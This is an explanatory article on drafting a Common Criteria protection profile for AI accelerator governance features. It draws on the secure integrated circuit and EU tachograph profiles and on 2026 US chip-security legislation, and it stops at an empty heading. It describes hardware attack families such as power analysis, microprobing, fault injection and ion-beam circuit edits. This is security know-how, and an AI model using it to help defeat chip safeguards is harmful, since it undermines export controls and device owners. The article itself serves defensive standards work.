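# Writing a Common Criteria protection profile for AI chip governance mechanisms

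## What a protection profile is, and what AI chip governance features do

A protection profile is a document that states the security needs of a type of product, such as passport chips or firewalls, independently of any vendor's design. It sets out what needs protection, against whom, under which assumptions, and how thoroughly an independent laboratory must check a product before it is certified. The format comes from the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, an international standard also published as ISO/IEC 15408. Governments in North America and Europe wrote the standard in the 1990s to replace their separate national schemes, and the current edition dates from 2022.

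AI chip governance mechanisms are features on or beside an AI accelerator, a processor (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) that trains and runs AI models in data centres. They let an outside party check where a chip is (location verification), check how much it has computed (usage metering), or decide whether it may run (licensing). The circuitry and firmware that implement these features make up the governance block.

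Unlike a company that buys a firewall, the holder of an accelerator (the party that physically possesses and runs it) may want its governance block to fail. That holder may be a state with its own chip laboratories. Common Criteria profiles already address hostile holders of bank cards and of the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. However, there appears to be no certified profile for governance features on accelerators, so any threat, objective or requirement drafted for them is for now an illustration, not based on adopted text.

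### One product from profile to certificate

The security chip inside a passport holds secret keys that a forger would like to read out. Many companies make such chips and many governments buy them, so it is simpler to state the security needs once, in a protection profile. Vendors, buyers or a government agency may write the profile. The one for these chips is the secure integrated circuit profile, now at version 2.0 (December 2025); four European chip makers wrote the 2014 edition together. A laboratory evaluates the profile itself for completeness and consistency, and a certification body then issues a certificate for it, before any chip is tested.

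A vendor with a new chip writes a security target, which is the counterpart of the profile for a single product. In it, the vendor names the target of evaluation (TOE), the exact product or part of a product that the laboratory will examine, together with its guidance documents. The choice of boundary matters a good deal because the laboratory does not examine anything outside it. The vendor may also claim conformance to the profile. If the profile requires strict conformance, the security target must include all of the profile's requirements, and the vendor may add others.

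Next the vendor pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the chip. The evaluators read the design documents, check how the vendor controls its development and production sites, repeat some of the vendor's tests and devise their own. Then they attack samples of the chip. How hard they try depends on the level the profile sets. Passport chips usually have to meet AVA_VAN.5, the highest component for vulnerability analysis, at which the evaluators act as an attacker with high attack potential. Attack potential is a points score for the effort an attack needs. The laboratory writes up its findings in a technical report, most of which stays confidential.

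The report goes to a certification body, usually a government agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) or France's ANSSI. Its staff oversee the laboratory's work, and if they accept the findings, they issue the certificate and publish a shorter certification report. About thirty governments have agreed to recognise one another's certificates, though in most cases only at the lower assurance levels. The certificate covers one version of the chip, in the configuration the security target describes, against the attacks known at the time. If the vendor changes the design, someone has to decide whether the old result still holds.

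Common Criteria does not itself require anyone to certify a chip. Passport authorities and payment networks require certified chips, and vendors comply to get the business. For governance features, the requirement would have to come from the verifier, the party that relies on the chip's reports, such as an export control agency or a treaty partner.

### The parts of a profile

A profile begins with an introduction to the type of product and a statement of which edition of the standard applies. Its core is the security problem definition that follows, where the author names the assets at stake and lists the threats to them. Each threat has an attacker and a harmful action, such as a forger probing the passport chip's circuits to read a key. The author may add organisational security policies, which are rules that the product or its environment must enforce even if no one has named a threat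 for them. For example, a policy might require every chip to carry a unique serial number.

The list ends with assumptions, which the author takes as true of the product's environment. The author of a passport chip profile might assume that the passport office guards its own keys before loading them. Evaluation does not test assumptions, and an attack that works by breaking one leaves the certificate formally valid. This is harmless when a friendly party looks after the environment. But an author who assumed that accelerators sit in a guarded server room would exclude attacks by the adversary, because the adversary is the chips' holder, who employs the guards.

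The security objectives come next, each a short statement of what the product (prefix O.) or its environment (prefix OE.) must achieve to solve the stated problem. The author must show that every threat, policy and assumption leads to at least one objective, and that every objective for the product leads to requirements that meet it. Evaluators check this tracing line by line, so an author can't list a threat and leave it unaddressed.

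A profile ends with two kinds of requirement. A functional requirement is a standardised statement of what the product must do, taken from a catalogue in the second part of the standard. Each requirement's code gives its class, family and component. In FPT_PHP.3, FPT is the class for protecting the product's own security functions, PHP is the family for physical protection, and 3 is the component for resistance to physical attack. FPT_PHP.1 is weaker, because a product can meet it just by making tampering detectable afterwards. Many components have blanks, and in FPT_PHP.3 the profile's author or the vendor fills in which kinds of tampering the product must resist and which of its parts must resist them. If nothing in the catalogue fits, the author can define an extended component in the same style.

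Assurance requirements are what the developer and the evaluator must do to justify confidence in the product. They cover design documents, user guidance, control of the factory, testing, and the search for vulnerabilities. In practice, they are easy to confuse with functional requirements. A requirement that the chip sign its location reports is functional, while a requirement that an expert evaluator with good equipment try to forge one is an assurance requirement.

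The evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, are predefined packages of assurance requirements. At EAL1 the evaluator does little more than test the product's functions against its documents. By EAL4 the evaluator also examines the design down to its modules, along with source code or circuit descriptions. EAL5 and EAL6 require more structured, semiformal descriptions of the design, and EAL7 requires the developer to verify the design with formal mathematics. A profile can augment a package, for example by raising the vulnerability analysis in EAL4 to AVA_VAN.5. Vendors mark augmented packages with a plus sign. The level reflects how deeply the evaluator checks the claims in the security target. A product with a trivial claim can reach a high level, so a buyer can learn little from the level without reading the claim.

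### Location verification, usage metering and licensing

Location verification lets a verifier narrow down where a chip can be. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the common proposal. A landmark server, at a known place, sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. The response time limits how far away the chip can be. The proof is a form of attestation, which is a statement about the chip's identity and state that the chip signs and the verifier checks with a key it trusts. The verifier learns that a particular chip was within some distance of the server at some moment, but not who was using it. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, a company can rent computing power abroad without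 importing any components.

Usage metering lets a verifier see how much work a chip has done over some period, and perhaps something about the kind of work. Nvidia's fleet management software already collects GPU utilisation, memory bandwidth and the performance of links between chips to help operators run their own data centres well, according to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A governance meter would also have to prevent the chip's holder from reducing or losing the recorded figures. Export law has begun to give verifiers a reason to want these figures. A US Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a certain amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries, as Holland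 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A meter on the chip could help check that amount, but a verifier would still need the data centre's records to identify the customer.

Under a licensing scheme, an issuer, which holds the signing keys, permits a chip to run for a set time or amount of work, and a chip without valid permission stops or slows down. Jacobs reports that Nvidia's present software can neither disable a GPU nor change its behaviour remotely. But US Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each processor checking its licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Failures in licensing also do more harm than failures in location reporting. A forged location report misleads the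 verifier but does not affect other holders' machines, whereas a thief who stole the issuer's keys might be able to run forbidden chips, and a fault in the licence check could stop honest customers' chips.

### Why the question is live

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, so that Commerce Department auditors can confirm the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The company will also check customers' sites after delivery. It had reportedly already made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian firms seeking official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of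 AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

Fleet Intelligence depends on a software agent that customers install and manage on their servers. The agent sends operating data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs and, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, adds cryptographic attestation that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact (TecnoAndroid). Giving customers control of the agent is sensible for fleet management, and Nvidia presents it as an answer to fears of back doors. But the agent is weak protection against a dishonest holder, because a location report can be false even if the hardware is genuine, and a buyer who obtained chips through a shell company has no reason to install the agent.

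TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and has not explained how auditors will verify location. Nvidia also has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The figure of 100,000 GPUs measures how widely customers use the tool, not how well it would withstand an attack, which a Common Criteria evaluation could examine.

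Congress may soon turn a company policy into a legal duty. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in the House in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, objected that the requirements were new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but that they never put this in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

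By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites unnamed people who said that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the Act in the final package. They also said that the bill had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and the Act was not yet law.

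The Chip Security Act covers more than location tracking, though press reports tend to describe it as a tracking mandate. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June for the House defence bill, has the fullest recent wording. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism. Its examples include periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks through a trusted landmark server. (An attestation here is a company's declaration, not a message that a chip signs.) The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), reads the committee's version in much the same way. An exporter might therefore be able to comply by taking inventory on site, if the Secretary of Commerce allowed it.

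Of the three governance features, only location verification has a clear place in the bill. Huizenga adds that nothing in the text directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. Such a law would not support licensing, and a location feature would have to rely on the security circuitry that accelerators already contain unless vendors chose to add more.

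Huizenga's text names no security standard for the mechanism, sets no Common Criteria level or test method, and requires no certification, even though the official title of the 2025 bill refers to issuing "standards with respect to chip security mechanisms". The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has reached a forbidden destination, and a mechanism outside the named examples must show this "with significant confidence". The Secretary would have to decide by regulation, within a year of enactment, how reliable the verification must be and how skilled an attacker it must withstand. That is a tight schedule for writing and certifying a new profile.

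The later assessments are a better opening for a protection profile. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three years, the Secretary would have to assess possible improvements, including how susceptible each method is to tampering and what it would cost to defeat one at scale. Huizenga also suggests research on "updating and clarifying relevant vulnerability and threat models". That work would require a list of threats, a description of the attacker and some measure of the attacker's effort, and a protection profile is an established format for recording all three.

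## How the secure integrated circuit profile states its security problem

Whichever governance feature a writer starts with, some circuit has to keep a secret key from the party that holds the chip. Makers of passport and bank card chips have worked on that problem for more than twenty years, so their profile is a natural model. The current edition, version 2.0, is *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025), by Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales. That September, Eurosmart, the trade association of Europe's digital security industry, allowed twelve days for comments on a draft (*Public Consultation on Draft PP-0084*, 2025). The laboratory SGS evaluated the finished text and BSI certified it as BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026, valid from 25 February 2026, according to the public certificate database sec-certs (*Security IC Platform Protection Profile including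 Functional Packages*).

The target of evaluation is the chip, with its processor, memories, communication ports, and security circuitry such as shields and sensors. It also includes configuration data, guidance documents and any firmware that the chip maker supplies. It excludes the embedded software, which is the operating system and applications that make the chip work as a passport or a bank card. Another company usually writes this software. The profile classes it as user data, along with the keys and personal details it handles, because the chip's circuits store and process all of it as content. The chip, the software and the data together make up the composite product.

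### Seven phases and one handover

The profile divides the life of a composite product into seven phases. Only the last of them gives rise to threats.

| Phase | What happens | How the profile covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer writes the embedded software | Assumptions |
| 2 | The chip maker designs the circuits and its own firmware | Assurance requirements |
| 3 | The factory makes and tests the chips and writes identification data into them | Assurance requirements |
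| 4 | A packaging company encloses the chips | Assurance requirements or an assumption, depending on the point of delivery |
| 5 | A manufacturer builds the chip into a card, passport or other device | Assumption |
| 6 | A personaliser loads the end user's data | Assumption |
| 7 | The end user has the product | Threats |

In the profile, delivery is the moment when the chip maker hands control of the chip to another company. It comes after phase 3 if the maker ships whole wafers (the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once) or loose chips cut from them, and after phase 4 if it ships packaged chips. Each vendor has to state in its security target which applies, and this determines how much of the supply chain the laboratory examines. Evaluators confirm that the chip maker applies its security controls up to delivery, including destroying scrap and tracking the number of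 wafers and chips. The profile assumes that the companies downstream guard the chips properly after delivery.

Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales write that typically no one can control the chip or its surroundings after deployment, in phase 7, and that people may keep and use the finished product anywhere in the world. They assume that any kind of interaction with the chip is possible, from odd signals on its contacts to permanent changes to its surface. They don't count on the packaging for protection, although many attacks require removing it first.

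A writer of a profile for governance features can assume that the chip is in hostile hands without asking anything new of Common Criteria laboratories, which have evaluated chips on that basis for years. However, the secure integrated circuit profile describes the user as someone who places value on the assets. This is true of a traveller whose passport holds her personal details, but much less true of a data centre operator who would like a usage meter to read low.

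### Three assets and four concerns

The assets are the composite product's user data (a passport's keys, say, or the balance on a payment card), the embedded software, both in storage and while it runs, and the security services that the chip offers to that software. The profile attaches four concerns to them:

- SC1: the integrity of user data
- SC2: the confidentiality of user data in the chip's protected memory areas
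- SC3: the correct operation of the security services
- SC4: deficient random numbers

SC4 seems more specific than the others. The profile includes it because a physical random number generator is the one security service that every conforming chip must offer, and because anyone who can predict the numbers may be able to predict the cryptographic keys that the software makes from them.

The secure integrated circuit profile does not list tampering as a threat, because it treats tampering only as a means of reaching user data. An attacker who alters the chip and gets no further has not yet succeeded. The profile also leaves out cloning, although it calls cloning the highest-level concern. To clone a chip's behaviour, a forger would have to write equivalent software, extract and interpret the user data, and build an equivalent chip. The chip's protections obstruct part of that work, and the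 embedded software and the personalisation process have to obstruct the rest, so the profile relies on the other threats to cover cloning indirectly. The writer of a governance profile might prefer to list cloning explicitly, since anyone with a copied key could answer location checks from a country other than the one the accelerator is in.

### Seven threats

Each threat is a short statement that begins "An attacker may". The profile names no particular attacker. The introduction lists only broad aims (fraud, unauthorised access to data and control of a system through the chip) and specifies high attack potential.

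In T.Leak-Inherent, the attacker learns secrets from signals the chip gives off in ordinary use, such as its power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or computation time. The best-known example is differential power analysis, in which the attacker records the power drawn during many encryptions and uses statistics to work out the key. T.Phys-Probing covers attackers who open the chip and measure inside it. They might place a fine needle on an internal wire to read its data, or image the voltages on the chip's surface without touching it.

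In T.Malfunction, the attacker pushes the chip outside its normal operating conditions. A brief dip in the supply voltage, or a flash of light on a register, can make the processor skip a check. The random number generator might also fail without anyone noticing, so that the embedded software receives constant values. In T.Phys-Manipulation, the attacker changes the chip's circuits or memory, for example by cutting the connection to an alarm sensor with a focused ion beam, a tool that chip makers use to repair and analyse circuits. The profile distinguishes the two threats by the knowledge they require, since an attacker has to learn a great deal about the chip's internal construction to find the right wire to cut.

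In T.Leak-Forced, the attacker causes a fault or alters the chip, then measures what leaks as a result. In differential fault analysis, for instance, the attacker compares correct and faulty results of the same encryption to find the key.

T.Abuse-Func concerns functions that should be out of use after delivery, especially the factory's test features. If a test command for reading out memory still worked in the field, an attacker might need only an ordinary card terminal, not a laboratory. Finally, in T.RND the attacker predicts the chip's random numbers or learns something about them. An ageing generator might start to produce some values more often than others, which would leave the attacker fewer keys to try.

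The profile's annex describes tools and techniques for these attacks, but only as illustrations. The previous edition, *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages* (Inside Secure, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, 2014), explains that readers should not expect a full list in such a document, because chips differ too much from one another and the list would instruct attackers.

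### One policy, two assumptions and ten objectives

P.Process-TOE, the only policy in the core profile, requires every chip to carry a unique and accurate identification, which the factory writes at the end of the production test. A governance profile would need a similar policy, because a location report is of little use unless the verifier knows which chip it concerns.

A.Process-Sec-IC is the assumption that security procedures protect the chip and its manufacturing and test data from copying, alteration and theft from delivery until the chip reaches the end user. A.Resp-Appl is the assumption that the embedded software treats sensitive data, especially keys, as its application requires. For example, a passport's software should not send a private key to any terminal that requests it.

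The objectives follow the same list. Seven share their names with the threats, from O.Leak-Inherent to O.RND, and O.Identification covers the policy. OE.Process-Sec-IC and OE.Resp-Appl turn the two assumptions into requirements on the downstream manufacturers and the embedded software. A table in the profile pairs each of these ten entries with a different objective.

Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales justify the match between threats and objectives in one short paragraph that covers all seven threats. They worded each objective to correspond directly to its threat, so meeting the objective removes the threat. A short justification is enough because each threat describes a method of attack. If the threat is that an attacker may probe the chip, the objective is that the chip shall protect against probing. People who already knew the attacks and the countermeasures seem to have written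 the threats and objectives together. Only the policy P.Process-TOE has a less direct match, because the chip can store an identification but the factory has to make sure that it is unique. Evaluators check the factory's part through the assurance requirements.

Evaluators can quickly follow a tracing that copies this layout. However, the tracing is a weak test of completeness, because an attack method that nobody thought of would be missing from both columns. The layout also only partly suits governance features. "The holder makes the chip appear to be in another country" describes an outcome, which the holder might reach by extracting a key, altering firmware or interfering with a landmark server. A threat stated as an outcome would need several objectives, some of them for the environment.

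### From T.Phys-Manipulation to the laboratory

Deriving requirements from objectives takes more work, and the threat T.Phys-Manipulation is a good example. Suppose an attacker wants to disable the circuit that guards a chip's memory. The attacker takes the chip out of its carrier, strips its layers by etching or grinding, photographs them and reconstructs the design. With that knowledge, the attacker opens a second sample and cuts or rewires the circuit with an ion beam or a laser. The threat covers such changes when they are made to modify user data, the embedded software, or the chip's security services or mechanisms.

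The matching objective, O.Phys-Manipulation, requires protection against reverse engineering, manipulation of the hardware and any data, and undetected manipulation of memory contents. An attack may still be possible, but the chip must be designed so that an attack takes a high combination of complex equipment, knowledge, skill and time, which the laboratory can score.

Two functional requirements meet the objective. The first, FDP_SDI.2, requires the chip to monitor stored user data for integrity errors and to act when it finds one. According to the profile, a chip may not be able to prevent changes to its memory, so the requirement is to detect them. The profile leaves blanks for the vendor to specify which errors the chip looks for and how it responds. A vendor might write that the chip checks an error-detecting code on every read and resets itself if the check fails.

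The profile itself fills in the blanks in FPT_PHP.3, resistance to physical attack, requiring every conforming chip to resist physical manipulation and physical probing of its security functions. The catalogue's wording has the product resist "by responding automatically", which is hard to apply to a chip without power, such as one in a stored passport. The profile therefore adds a refinement, a clarification that narrows a standard requirement. It states that a chip can't detect attacks on all of its elements, and that "responding automatically" means having countermeasures permanently in place. These can include a layout that is hard to reverse-engineer or a sensor that triggers a reset.

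Under a note to FPT_PHP.3, a chip still satisfies its requirements if it detects an attack and stops working. This suits a bank card, because the attacker can't extract secrets from a chip that has stopped working. But if a governance block stopped working while the accelerator kept running, the holder could use the accelerator without the block's controls, so a governance profile would also have to state what happens to the accelerator.

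The vendor has to supply evidence of the protective mechanisms, such as layout design principles, because evaluators can't check this kind of resistance just by sending commands and reading the replies. The evaluators then attack samples under AVA_VAN.5, and the chip fails if they find a practical attack below the required attack potential.

The other objectives lead to requirements in the same way, although here the mapping is far from one to one.

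| Objective | Functional requirements | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| O.Leak-Inherent | FDP_ITT.1, FPT_ITT.1, FDP_IFC.1 | Prevent disclosure of data that the chip processes or moves between its parts |
| O.Phys-Probing | FDP_SDC.1, FPT_PHP.3 | Keep stored data confidential and resist physical attack |
| O.Malfunction | FRU_FLT.2, FPT_FLS.1 | Work correctly within set conditions and go to a secure state outside them |
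| O.Phys-Manipulation | FDP_SDI.2, FPT_PHP.3 | Detect errors in stored data and resist physical attack |
| O.Leak-Forced | FDP_ITT.1, FPT_ITT.1, FDP_IFC.1, FRU_FLT.2, FPT_FLS.1, FPT_PHP.3 | Block both the fault and the leak that would follow |
| O.Abuse-Func | FMT_LIM.1, FMT_LIM.2 and the six for O.Leak-Forced | Limit what test features can do and when anyone can use them |
| O.Identification | FAU_SAS.1 | Let the factory store identification data |
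| O.RND | FCS_RNG.1 and the six for O.Leak-Forced | Generate random numbers of a stated quality |

FPT_PHP.3 supports five of the eight objectives because an attacker who can rewire a chip can switch off its other protections. In the profile's table, the entry for O.Leak-Forced is described as including all the requirements for O.Phys-Manipulation, but its itemised list omits FDP_SDI.2. The omission makes no practical difference because the chip must meet FDP_SDI.2 anyway, but a writer who borrows from a certified profile should still check its tables.

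### Five optional packages

A vendor may add any of five functional packages to the core profile. Each package has its own threats or policies, objectives and requirements, and a vendor that adds a package can't select only some of its requirements.

The authentication package deals with T.Masquerade-TOE, in which someone makes a chip that falsely identifies itself as genuine. Unlike the earlier threats, this one needs two objectives, one for the chip to prove its identity and one for someone in the environment to check the proof. The vendor also decides what "identity" means. Passport makers may give many chips the same private key to protect passport holders' personal data, but a verifier looking for one particular accelerator would need each chip to have a different key.

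Two of the packages cover loaders, which are functions that load software and data onto the chip after delivery. Package Loader 1 is for loaders used only in secured environments, such as a card factory, and requires the manufacturer to shut the loader down irreversibly after its intended use. Package Loader 2 is for loaders that stay in service once the end user has the product. It requires access control, a protected channel to an authorised user, and a way for the chip to detect whether data was altered in transit. A governance block that accepted firmware updates in a data centre would be in the situation Package Loader 2 addresses.

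A vendor that uses the cryptographic services package states which algorithms and key sizes the chip supports and how it destroys keys. The fifth package, address-based access control, lets the embedded software divide the memory into areas and restrict each program to its own. It counters the threat T.Addr-Access, in which one piece of software reads or changes another's data, by accident or on purpose.

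### The minimum level of assurance

Every conforming chip must reach at least EAL4, augmented with ALC_DVS.2, ALC_FLR.2 and AVA_VAN.5. The profile also demands strict conformance.

ALC_DVS.2 requires the developer to describe the security controls where it designs and produces the chip, and to justify that they are sufficient. This matters more for chips than for most software, because an attacker who has the design doesn't need to reverse-engineer the chip. Inside Secure, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics acknowledged that relying on a secret design conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that the security of a cryptographic algorithm should depend only on the secrecy of its keys. ALC_FLR.2 requires the developer to have procedures for receiving reports of security flaws, tracking them and sending out corrections. The four companies chose AVA_VAN.5 because they assume that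 attackers with high attack potential will target chips in payment and digital signature systems.

Vendors often exceed the minimum. One Infineon chip family holds a 2025 German certificate at EAL6 augmented, under the older edition of the profile (sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*). Together with version 2.0, BSI certified a companion document for vendors who want stronger evidence on selected functions. According to Eurosmart (2026), its modules cover authentication, loaders, address-based access control and the limits on test features at a higher level of assurance. That level includes ADV_SPM.1, which requires a formal model of the security policy. A vendor can therefore use formal methods where they matter most and leave the rest of the chip at the ordinary level.

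### What changed after 2014

The security problem hardly changed. Both editions have the same assets, concerns and names for the seven threats, and the 2014 edition had already taken nearly all of its security problem definition from one written in 2007. The list could stay stable because its threats describe broad families of attack. The details that go out of date are in separate supporting documents on attack methods and scoring, which the certification schemes update regularly. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales advise vendors to record which version of the attack document their evaluation used. Attacks on location checks and meters are also likely to change quickly, so the writer of a governance profile would do well to describe them in a separate document.

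Most of the revision adapts the text to the 2022 edition of Common Criteria. The 2014 version had to define extended components for random numbers, limits on test features, confidential storage and proof of identity, because the catalogue lacked them. The 2022 catalogue includes all of these as standard components, and only FAU_SAS.1, for storing identification data, remains an extension. New components for measuring distance or counting work may likewise become standard later.

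The profile also changed in substance. Its minimum assurance requirements now include ALC_FLR.2, and developers must list third-party components so that evaluators can search for known weaknesses in them. One general cryptographic package replaced three that covered Triple DES, AES and hash functions. The profile also gained the package for address-based access control, adapted from a 2002 Eurosmart document. Thales joined the sponsors and Inside Secure left. Eurosmart is already preparing version 3 to incorporate the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, so a governance profile built on version 2.0 would have to keep up with changes to the profile beneath it.

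### What the chip leaves to its software

The chip cannot distinguish public data from secret data, so it protects everything in the protected memory areas unless the embedded software discloses or changes it. Under A.Resp-Appl, the embedded software is responsible for treating the data sensibly. According to the profile, the chip cannot prevent malicious embedded software from compromising or modifying user data.

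A governance block built around such a chip might have firmware that counts an accelerator's operations and stores the total. The chip can keep the total intact and sign it with a key that is very hard to extract. But if the firmware counts only half the work, or the holder feeds the firmware false readings from the accelerator, the chip will protect and sign the wrong number. Location checks have a similar limit. A signature can show that a certain key took part in an exchange, but the claim about distance depends on how a server outside the chip measured the delay.

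Timekeeping is another gap in the profile. The profile defines FAU_SAS.1 partly because the catalogue's usual audit requirement includes the date and time in each record, and the chip has no real-time clock. A passport chip can do without one, but a meter that reports monthly usage or a licence that expires on a set date needs a trustworthy source of time.

Common Criteria uses composite evaluation to add what the chip leaves out. The laboratory that evaluated the chip gives a summary of its findings to the evaluators of the finished product, who reuse those results and concentrate on the embedded software running on the chip. The summary may include extra tests for the combination, because some requirements on the software become clear only when evaluators try a particular attack on the hardware. The software has its own security target and may have its own profile, and an author would have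 to state in those documents what makes a reported location or count true.

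## The tachograph profiles, written for devices whose holders may cheat

A security chip can keep a record intact but can't check that it was true when it arrived. The EU's digital tachograph, which records the working hours of lorry and coach drivers, has to produce records that are both intact and true. The people who hold it often have a reason to falsify them. A driver may normally drive for no more than nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). A driver who hides two extra hours can deliver sooner than a competitor who stops, which also benefits the haulage company.

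A motion sensor on the gearbox sends signals to the vehicle unit, a box in the cab with a clock, a memory, a printer and two card slots. Drivers identify themselves to the unit with smart cards. Second-generation tachographs also record the vehicle's position, using a satellite receiver either inside the vehicle unit or in a separate housing. The vehicle unit, the motion sensor, the cards and the external receiver each have a protection profile.

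The profile closest to a usage meter is the European Commission's *Digital Tachograph Vehicle Unit (VU PP)* (2021), version 1.15. EU law creates the demand for Common Criteria certificates by requiring a manufacturer to have one for its vehicle unit before it can obtain type approval, the official permission to put a model into use. The profile sets the assurance level at EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5, as for passport chips, and with ATE_DPT.2, which requires the developer to test the device in more detail against its design.

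### Assets, roles and an attacker with a valid card

The first two assets in the table are the primary ones. The others matter because the primary assets depend on them.

| Asset | Properties to maintain |
|---|---|
| User data that the unit records or stores, such as driver activity | Integrity, authenticity |
| User data that passes between the unit and other devices, including motion and location data | Integrity, authenticity |
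| Design information | Confidentiality, integrity, authenticity |
| Software | Integrity, authenticity, and confidentiality for some parts |
| Hardware | Integrity |
| Secret and private keys | Confidentiality, integrity, authenticity |
| Public keys and certificates | Integrity, authenticity |
| Internal clock | Integrity |
| Digital map, which the unit uses to detect border crossings | Integrity, authenticity |

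The profile does not require either primary asset to stay confidential, whereas a passport chip exists largely to protect secrets. The clock is itself an asset because a record of hours is useless if the time is wrong.

The profile defines four kinds of legitimate human user: drivers, companies, workshops and controllers (the police and other inspectors). Each has its own type of card, and the inserted card determines what the unit allows. A workshop card, for example, opens the calibration mode. The unit also distinguishes devices with valid credentials from "unknown equipment" without them.

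The European Commission defines the attacker as a person, or a process acting for a person, who tries to undermine the security policy and has at most high attack potential. The attacker may take any role the unit recognises. A driver who has authenticated with a genuine card can therefore be the attacker, and so can the company that owns the lorry.

Workshops are a partial exception. The Commission assumes that the calibration phase is trustworthy, and concludes that no attacker is present while someone uses a workshop card. So the unit doesn't have to protect the card's PIN as it passes from the keypad to the card.

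### Six ways to falsify a meter

Six of the profile's eighteen threats resemble what a holder might do to a usage meter.

In T.Motion_Sensor, the attacker adds, changes, deletes or replays motion signals. If the signals disappear while the lorry is moving, the driver seems to be resting. T.Fake_Devices covers counterfeit equipment, such as a false sensor that always reports a standstill. In T.Calibration_Parameters, someone uses a unit with the wrong settings. The unit converts the sensor's signals into distance and speed using settings for the particular vehicle, so if those are wrong, it can process every signal correctly and still record the wrong distance and speed.

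T.Clock is the threat that an attacker changes the unit's internal clock. If the clock ran slow, the unit might record an hour of driving as fifty minutes. T.Power_Supply is the threat that an attacker cuts, lowers or raises the supply voltage to disturb recording. T.Stored_Data covers changes to records or keys already in memory.

The vehicle unit counters none of these six threats alone.

| Threat | What the unit does | What people do |
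|---|---|---|
| T.Motion_Sensor | Authenticates the sensor, protects the link and logs errors | Approve sensor models and inspect installations |
| T.Fake_Devices | Authenticates connected devices and logs failures | Look for unapproved equipment and missing seals |
| T.Calibration_Parameters | Lets only workshops calibrate, and keeps the settings intact | Approve workshops, enter true settings and check the calibration records |
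| T.Clock | Lets only workshops make full time adjustments | Set the clock properly and check the record of adjustments |
| T.Power_Supply | Keeps working reliably and logs interruptions | Check the record of interruptions |
| T.Stored_Data | Controls access and logs integrity errors | Certify software updates and check the record of errors |

The tachograph profile has ten objectives for the vehicle unit and twenty-one for its environment. The core of the secure integrated circuit profile has eight for the chip and two for its environment. Some of the difference arises because the tachograph profile lists separate objectives for design and manufacture, but most of its other environment objectives are tasks for workshops, card issuers and the police.

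To stay compatible with older equipment, the vehicle unit has to accept first-generation driver, company and control cards, which use 1,024-bit RSA keys and the SHA-1 hash function, both too weak by current standards. A workshop can permanently switch off support for these cards, but only after the Commission has started a procedure asking workshops to do so.

### Cross-checks and suspect data

Second-generation units compare the motion sensor's speed with that from an independent source, the satellite receiver. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), as first adopted, the unit calculates the difference between the two speeds at least every ten seconds. It discards the largest differences from the last five minutes of movement and averages the rest. If this average stays above 10 km/h for five uninterrupted minutes of movement, the unit records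 a "vehicle motion conflict". To fool the unit, a driver would have to falsify both sources consistently.

The unit also compares its clock with satellite time. If they differ by more than a minute, it records the conflict, corrects its clock and doesn't compare the two again for twelve hours. This makes T.Clock harder to carry out from inside the cab. However, a forged satellite signal might set the clock wrong, although the unit would log the change.

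The unit handles suspect data differently depending on its source. If data from a card, an external receiver or the motion sensor fails an authenticity check, the unit logs the error. It then discards the card or receiver data but still uses the motion data. If the motion sensor repeatedly fails to authenticate itself, the unit logs this, warns the user and continues to accept unsecured motion signals.

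Rejecting the data could be worse than accepting it, because a driver could then stop the record just by damaging the sensor's connection. Unlike someone attacking a bank card, a driver who wants to hide hours would benefit if the device shut down. But when the device keeps recording, any false data enters the record with only a log entry to mark it, which helps only if someone reads the log.

### The satellite receiver and its boundaries

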